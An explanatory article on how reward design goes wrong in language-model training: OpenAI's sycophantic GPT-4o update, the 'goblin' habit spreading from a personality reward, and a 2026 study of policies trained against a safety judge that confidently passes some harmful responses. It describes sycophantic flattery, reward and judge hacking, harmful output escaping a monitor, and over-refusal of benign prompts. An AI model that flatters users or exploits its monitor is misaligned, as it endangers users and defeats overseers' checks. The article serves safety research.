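OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also added fresher data and changed the model's memory of past conversations.

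OpenAI knew what it had added and could see that the released model was more sycophantic, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company did not publish how much weight each reward had, or an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward.

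The new reward cannot be the whole cause, because the version OpenAI restored was reportedly too sycophantic as well. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from late March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first note on the incident, describes that version as more balanced. It also mentions thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, so earlier updates may have contained a milder form of the same problem.

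### How a small reward can change the winner

Suppose a user wants to send their whole family a furious message tonight and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. One response suggests waiting until morning, and another praises the user's courage. The scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Existing rewards | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs weighted 0.2 | Total with thumbs weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
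| Wait until morning | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Praise for the user's courage | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.98 | 2.25 |

The praise scores higher overall once the weight on the thumbs reward exceeds 0.4. If the existing rewards had given the praise only 0.5, the weight would have needed to exceed 3. A small new term therefore changes the result only where the older scores are close. Close scores may be common in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

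Training then magnifies the difference. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under the existing rewards suggests waiting in 88% of its responses. With the thumbs reward weighted at 0.5, that falls to 38%.

In the same example, separate tests can miss a combined effect. At a weight of 0.2, the thumbs reward leaves the cautious response ahead by 0.10. Suppose the changes to memory and data each shift the comparison another 0.06 toward praise. None of the three changes reverses the order alone, but together they put the praise ahead by 0.02. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them. It also evaluates the combined model, but in April 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy.

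### Earlier evidence that people reward agreement

Research had already linked sycophancy to preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

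Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response was preferred, though it did not always rank first. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so the data contained a preference for truth as well as a modest preference for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. Crowd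 workers without internet access also became less reliable at choosing the truth as the misconceptions got harder.

Stronger optimisation against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. Best-of-n sampling reduced some forms of sycophancy, but it reduced them more when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model scored. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

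More recent work suggests that at least one form of sycophancy develops after pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but it appeared in every model with further training. Because that further training includes supervised fine-tuning, the result does not show that reward models are the cause.

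### When labeller bias becomes a reward for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased choices produce a biased reward. For a prompt containing a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average for correction when

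$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}}\succ y_{\text{correct}})}{P(y_{\text{correct}}\succ y_{\text{agree}})}\right] > 0.$$

The average is taken over pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, and it depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how common. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is −0.11. The reward then favours correction, even though labellers prefer agreement in most pairs.

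To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took a set of factual questions in which the user makes a mistaken suggestion, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Open reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

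Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will tend to prefer agreement. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are collected this way, so the person hoping to hear that the furious message is a good idea also rates the reply. Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages too, but they were paid to do so and had less reason to want a particular answer.

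Collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about labelling conditions that affect a whole group of raters at once. The raters still agree with one another, so measuring their agreement does not reveal the bias.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. If every agreeing response scored 1.2 and every correcting one 1.0, the penalty would be 0.2. The trained policy would then agree with the false belief as often as the starting model did, so any existing sycophancy would remain. The method also requires a detector for agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

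### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. When a well-meaning user asks for advice, for example about a family quarrel, the person at risk from a bad answer is often that user.

The A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model, measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the tests were poor evidence that the reward was sound. Preferences and usage can also favour flattery. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

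The expert testers were the only check that gave a warning. OpenAI wrote that some of them felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. According to the newspaper, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version before its release. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the newspaper's account suggests a clearer warning. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

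### Why OpenAI treated flattery as a safety problem

OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns. It also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to take validation seriously, but they do not measure the harm from the April update. The update was fully available for only a few days, and the cases extend well beyond that period. A list of cases also cannot show how many crises would have happened anyway.

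OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an early trial to users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce known limitations with each update.

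OpenAI later scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s are alive basic facts benchmarks and the model card*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* describes new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. But the commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

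### A reward for being nerdy

The second failure was much less serious and easier to measure. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

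A word can become more common for harmless reasons. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, and notes that frequency alone does not establish one. A stronger clue came with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI compared the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

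The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference even if the reward had no error. To check the reward itself, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same tasks from reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores on average to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward had also come to favour one particular way of being playful.

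### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them because the same network is used in both settings. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both. For example, if the rate quadrupled from 1% to 4% with the instructions, it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% without them.

Reusing the model's outputs could then strengthen the habit. Developers often use one model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the next. If rewarded responses contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins before its own reinforcement learning starts. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were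 relevant.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses mention a goblin, each round of reinforcement learning triples the odds, and each new model starts by imitating the last one's responses. The rate then rises to about 3%, 8% and 21% over three rounds. The reward causes this growth, since imitation alone would keep the rate at 1%. If developers remove the reward after the third round, the next model still starts at 21%. A KL penalty will not bring the rate down, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already mentions goblins that often.

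OpenAI's evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

| Claim | OpenAI's evidence | What it did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | How much higher the scores were |
| The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality | Similar relative increases with and without its instructions | How often the words appeared in either setting |
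| Reused outputs reinforced the habit | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | A model trained without those examples |

Bogdanovici makes a similar criticism in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, asking how much of the effect came from the instructions, the reward, the fine-tuning data and users who imitated the model. GPT-5.5 provides some indirect evidence, because it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. The instructions therefore cannot explain the increase, although the two models differ in other ways too.

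OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Training of GPT-5.5 began before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. The instruction suppressed the words without removing the model's tendency to use them, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

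### What goblins reveal about harmful habits

The same mechanism could spread harmful habits, such as overconfident medical advice, from a setting where the reward slightly favoured them to others. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI noticed the problem only because the error was a single noun, which anyone can search for. A shift in how a model frames uncertain choices would be much harder to find. It would also be harder to build a filter for overconfidence, since no list of words identifies it.

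The essay also suggests that rewards may affect behavior outside their intended settings far more often than anyone notices. This is plausible, but one incident can't show how often it happens. OpenAI found the goblins because they were conspicuous, and nobody has counted the rewards whose effects stayed within their intended settings.

A goblin metaphor barely affects a response's correctness or safety, so no other reward discouraged it, whereas harmful habits such as giving dangerous medical advice should lose points on both. The goblins therefore show how far an error can spread when no other reward opposes it. The GPT-4o update is better evidence about errors that another reward does oppose, because OpenAI believed its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy until the balance between rewards changed. But in that case the harmful behaviour was part of what the new reward measured,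 and no one has shown that it spread from one setting to another.

Some reward errors may produce no visible misbehaviour to count. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing system that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its behaviour looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

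Controlled experiments could separate the causes that OpenAI's account does not distinguish, and two studies have used the goblin example in such experiments. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) adds goblin metaphors to preference data and tests whether changing the reward can stop a model from learning them through DPO. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) generates responses to 10,000 ordinary prompts under an instruction modelled on OpenAI's Nerdy personality, keeps those that mention a goblin, and uses them to study how a narrow habit generalises after fine-tuning.

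## A safety judge used as the reward in 2026

OpenAI traced the flattery and the goblins to its rewards only after it had released the models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for a reward's errors before and during training. They trained two small chat models with GRPO, using as the reward Jev, a commercial judge that returned the probability that a response was harmful. Jev gave some harmful responses a probability close to zero, and the researchers wanted to know whether training would make such responses more common.

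### A judge that returns a probability

Jev is a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe. It takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each one, without generating text. Lee and colleagues gave it a prompt and a response and asked whether the response meaningfully helped cause harm. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this probability has a fixed meaning, so developers can compare it across prompts. Jev costs about $2 for a whole training run.

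TypeSafe trained Jev with a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the method bases its rewards on proper scoring rules, which give the best average result when the stated probability is the true one. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If 30% of some kind of response is harmful, a stated probability of p has an average penalty of

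$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2,$$

which is smallest at p = 0.3. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested Jev on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. With one generic question, its median AUROC was 0.886, which means that it ranked a failing response above an acceptable one about 89% of the time.

### The confidence threshold

Jev's confidence in a verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 93%, so a response counts as safe if its harm probability is below 7% and as harmful if it is 93% or above. Anything in between can go to a second, stronger judge.

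*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that this design is appealing because a judge that is weaker and cheaper than the system it oversees has to detect when it needs further guidance. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, had already used the idea in RLHF by sending the comparisons a reward model was uncertain about to a language model. This worked much better than sending randomly chosen comparisons at the same cost.

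The danger is that the first judge passes a harmful response with high confidence, so the response never reaches the second judge. If Jev also supplies the reward, the policy receives nearly the maximum reward for that response.

Lee and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled responses. This rule limits the overall error rate of these verdicts, so it does not separately limit the share of harmful responses that pass.

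### Thirty misses and no false alarms

The researchers then tested Jev on 1,609 other human-labelled responses, of which 267 were harmful. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful ones, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. They also compared Jev with two open safety classifiers, with each judge sending the 19.4% of responses it was least confident about to a second judge.

| Judge | Expected calibration error | Harmful responses confidently passed | Harmless responses confidently flagged |
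|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.014 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.049 | 29 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 0.056 | 33 | 1 |

Jev's probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies, yet it missed about as much harm as the other two. Such misses are consistent with good calibration and can even be expected from it. About 1,300 of the 1,609 responses cleared the threshold. Suppose Jev was perfectly calibrated and judged 1,200 of them harmless, giving each a 2.5% chance of being harmful. It would then have missed 30 harmful responses. If it flagged the other 100 with 97.5% confidence, it would have raised only two or three false alarms. Misses would far outnumber false alarms because most of the responses are harmless.

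Calibration also holds only for the mix of responses in the test. In the example, if a policy learned to write only responses like the 30 misses, the judge would still assign them a harm probability of 2.5%, although all of them would be harmful.

The result could have been worse and still met the 95% rule, which allows 64 errors in about 1,300 confident verdicts. If all 64 had been misses, Jev would have passed nearly a quarter of the harmful responses. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

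A different classifier would not have been a good backup. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 cases that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have shared about 3 of Jev's misses. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found even more overlap when judges marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Three inexpensive language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors.

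### The share and the amount of harm that passes

Lee and colleagues used two measures to track confident misses during training. Let N be the number of responses to harmful prompts, H the number of those responses that are harmful, and M the number of confident misses. Then

$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N}.$$

They call the first the gate-pass rate and the second the passed-harm rate. The two can move in opposite directions:

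| Per 1,000 responses to harmful prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 20 |
| Confident misses | 20 | 10 |
| Other harmful responses | 80 | 10 |
| Share of harm that passes | 20% | 50% |
| Amount of harm that passes | 2% | 1% |

The policy in this example has become safer, and the amount of undetected harm has halved. The undetected share of harm rose because training removed detectable harm faster than it removed the harm Jev missed. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. They call it escape when the amount of undetected harm rises.

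Measuring H and M requires another judge. The primary reference was Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, and the second was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI. Neither affected the reward. The researchers compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. A reward passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in amount was below zero, and it met the criterion for escape if the whole interval was above zero. If the interval included zero, humans audited the run.

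### Probability rewards and 0/1 rewards

The policies were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already trained to follow instructions. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool. The main reward on these prompts was 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, so a response with a 4% chance of harm received a reward of 0.96. Borderline and ordinary prompts had a separate reward that fell as the probability of a refusal rose. Each run lasted 300 steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

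Under the primary reference, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. But the share rose in nine of the 11 runs. The 0/1 reward used the same judge but gave 1 to every response with a harm probability below 50% and 0 to the rest. The table gives Qwen3Guard's results for two Llama runs with each reward.

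| Reward | Harmful responses | Amount passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| 0/1, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| 0/1, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

The share rose with both rewards, but the amount rose only with the 0/1 reward. Both increases under the 0/1 reward were significant, so it met the criterion for escape on Llama. The researchers did not try the 0/1 reward on Qwen.

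GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a harmful prompt. Seven are refusals, each of which Jev gives a 1% probability of harm. The eighth is harmful, but Jev misses it and gives it only 5%. The 0/1 reward gives all eight a 1, so the group provides no training signal. The probability reward gives each refusal 0.99 and the miss 0.95. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each refusal gets 0.38 and the miss gets −2.65. Training then discourages the miss even though Jev passed it with 95% confidence. This requires Jev to give the miss a slightly higher probability of harm than the refusals.

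On Llama, the 0/1 reward gave all eight responses the same score in 92% of harmful-prompt groups, compared with 70–75% for the main probability reward. Lee and colleagues also note that when scores within a group did differ, the 0/1 reward spread them much more widely, with a typical standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.06. That is a weaker explanation, because GRPO's normalisation removes most of the difference in scale.

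Under the 0/1 reward, the rise on medical and mental-health prompts was 5.2 percentage points in one run and 6.7 in the other, compared with about 1 point on the other prompts. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the second reference did not confirm it.

### When the two references disagreed

The researchers also trained Llama with WildGuard's probability as the reward and a threshold of 99%. Measured with Qwen3Guard, passed harm stayed at about 0.2%. Measured with gpt-oss, it rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of the 310 responses from late in training behind this rise as unsafe.

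A developer who relied on Qwen3Guard alone would have seen no sign of a problem. Lee and colleagues recommend using two references because one that resembles the reward judge may miss the same things. They did not have people check the WildGuard runs, so the escape could be real or gpt-oss could be too strict. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also gives reason for caution about Qwen3Guard, the primary reference, which was among the strongest classifiers in the paper's tests but was relatively often wrong with more than 90% confidence.

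### Attack success, over-refusal and helpfulness

The final models were tested on standard benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and OR-Bench-Hard, like XSTest, tests for over-refusal. For helpfulness, gpt-oss compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, where a score of 50% means a tie. Each table cell gives the results of two runs.

| Model and reward | Harmful requests that succeed | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate against starting model |
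|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, 0/1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
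| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The 0/1 reward would have looked acceptable on these benchmarks alone, because it nearly halved attack success and reduced over-refusal on Llama. The increase in confident misses appeared only in measurements during training.

The probability reward made both models less helpful. To counter this, the researchers also had Jev rate answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness, from 0 to 4, and added the rating to the reward. Llama then beat its starting model on AlpacaEval and was safer than with the probability alone. Qwen improved too but remained less helpful than before training. It refused 26.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in one run and 70.2% in another with the same settings, so over-refusal is still a problem with this method.

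Attack success also depends on when training stops. In the second Llama run with the plain probability reward, it rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. Lee and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints instead of only the last.

### What people made of the misses

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two other Llama runs with the probability reward. These included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Under the final human labels, only 13.3% of the 60 were harmful. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe, the category used to measure the share and amount, 11.1% were harmful. Using Qwen3Guard as the reference had therefore overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

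In the first Llama run in the earlier table, the rate of harmful responses that the judge passed appeared to fall from 1.48% to 0.54%. If only 11.1% of these apparent misses were real throughout the run, the actual rate fell from about 0.16% to 0.06%. The audit cannot confirm that fall because it sampled only the end of training.

The two annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's κ was 0.21, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A third of the 60 responses got a harmful label from at least one annotator, but no confident miss got one from both. Careful people may also disagree about many of these responses.

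This affects one of the paper's most striking results. People labelled 10 of Jev's confident passes harmful. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in the training runs, flagged none of them, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged one each. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shared blind spot, and the offline overlap with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard supports that interpretation. But there were only 10 responses, and the annotators did not agree on any of them, so some of the language models' verdicts may be defensible.

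### What the second judge added

Other judges could more easily improve on Jev's uncertain verdicts. Among the audited responses in the uncertain range, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones.

When GPT-4o mini's verdicts replaced Jev's in this range during training, Llama refused 49.7% and 39.3% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% under the plain probability reward. Attack success did not clearly improve, and in one Qwen run it ended at 23.7%, almost the same as before training. The researchers recommend using language-model judges only for monitoring, though a stronger second judge might do better as part of the reward.

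Results on other tasks are more encouraging. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to compare pairs of answers and sent the 31% of pairs with uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch found that similar combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

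The kind of judgement may explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev fell furthest behind GPT-6 on mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to work out the answer, and GPT-6 could correct many of its errors. The two were about equally accurate on refusals of harmful requests, so GPT-6 had less to correct. Jev's confidence was also less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. At 90% confidence or more, its error rate was 7.9% on those pairs and 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate.

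### The four validation stages

Commercial judges sometimes change while a developer is still using them. Lee and colleagues turned their checks into four stages and specified what to repeat when TypeSafe releases a new version of Jev.

| Stage | What the developer does | After a new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Before training | Choose the questions and the confidence threshold | Keep the threshold if it still meets the 95% rule |
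| 1. Offline | Test the direction of errors, calibration, shared misses and resistance to added claims of safety | Repeat on every test response |
| 2. During training | Measure the share and amount of passed harm with two references | Repeat with new training runs |
| 3. Human audit | Have people label late responses, especially apparent misses | Repeat if stage 2 is inconclusive |

Replacing the judge with a different one requires all four stages again.

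The study covered one such update, from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 offline test responses cost 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30, still had no confident false alarms, and agreed with the old version on at least 98% of verdicts in every dataset. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it from 93% to 86%, but only because one or two of the 100 calibration responses had changed. Lee and colleagues kept the old threshold because such a small change did not justify letting more responses pass unchecked.

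The evidence for stage 2 after an update is weaker. The Llama runs used the old version and the Qwen runs used the new one, so the researchers never trained the same policy against both. They also fixed only the threshold rule in advance. The other criteria are recommendations drawn from this study, and it is too early to know how well they work elsewhere. Four of the 11 probability-reward runs were inconclusive at stage 2, and the human audit covered two of them.

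### Other evidence on calibration

A model can have low calibration error and still miss much more harmful content than Jev. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on seven safety benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B missed 8% but flagged 85% of harmless content.

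Hu recommends measuring calibration error separately for harmful and harmless items. For OLMo, the figures were 0.31 for harmful items and 0.06 for harmless ones, but even a perfectly calibrated judge will have such a gap. In the example with 1,200 passed responses, the judge is 97.5% confident that the 30 harmful ones are harmless, and it is wrong about all of them. The separate figures show which errors a judge makes, but they do not prove that its probabilities need correcting.

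The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

With T = 2.7, the value that suited OLMo, a probability of 95% becomes 75% and one of 5% becomes 25%. A probability of 50% stays the same, and so does the order of the responses. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's tests without changing any verdicts. A fixed confidence threshold would send more responses to the second judge after this correction, but lowering the threshold to match would restore the original split. Temperature scaling also can't separate a harmful response from a harmless one if both score 2%.

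Calibration also has to be checked on each task. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.014 when it judged whether Lee and colleagues' 1,609 test responses were harmful, but 0.068 on the decisions of AI agents in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026). When Li and colleagues fitted temperatures to small samples, the correction improved Jev's probabilities on a test of factual accuracy but made them worse on two sets of preference pairs.

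Calibration can do little for a judge whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a safety classifier that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. A single temperature reduced the label-only classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%, but 99.8% of the reasoning classifier's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. Anthropic had the same problem in 2022 with AI labels based on step-by-step reasoning. Used as a reward, a classifier with such extreme scores would behave much like the 0/1 version of Jev, and a confidence threshold would send almost nothing to a second judge.

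Reward models can also be badly calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a model to assign a probability to each quality level instead of giving a single score. On RewardBench, the model's calibration error was 5.2% and its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 26.7% and 69.6% for the baseline. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy were usually, but not always, better calibrated.

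Recalibration can remove some errors that are consistently in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied reward models that estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. Their estimates were consistently too high, and calibration brought the average error close to zero. Jev's errors on harmful responses are different because its average probabilities were already nearly right.

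### Larger policies

Lee and colleagues trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and ran most rewards only twice per model. Research on mathematics suggests that confident misses could be a bigger problem with more capable policies. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini checked solutions without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, although the larger model made fewer mistakes.

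They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. The error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3% according to GPT-4o mini, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run without a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense, but it shows how misleading a judge's own statistics can be when nobody measures the errors independently.

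A direct test with GRPO supports the same conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against language models that judged their mathematics. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy on new problems rose by at most 4 percentage points in each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. Policies exploited the more accurate judges less, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy.
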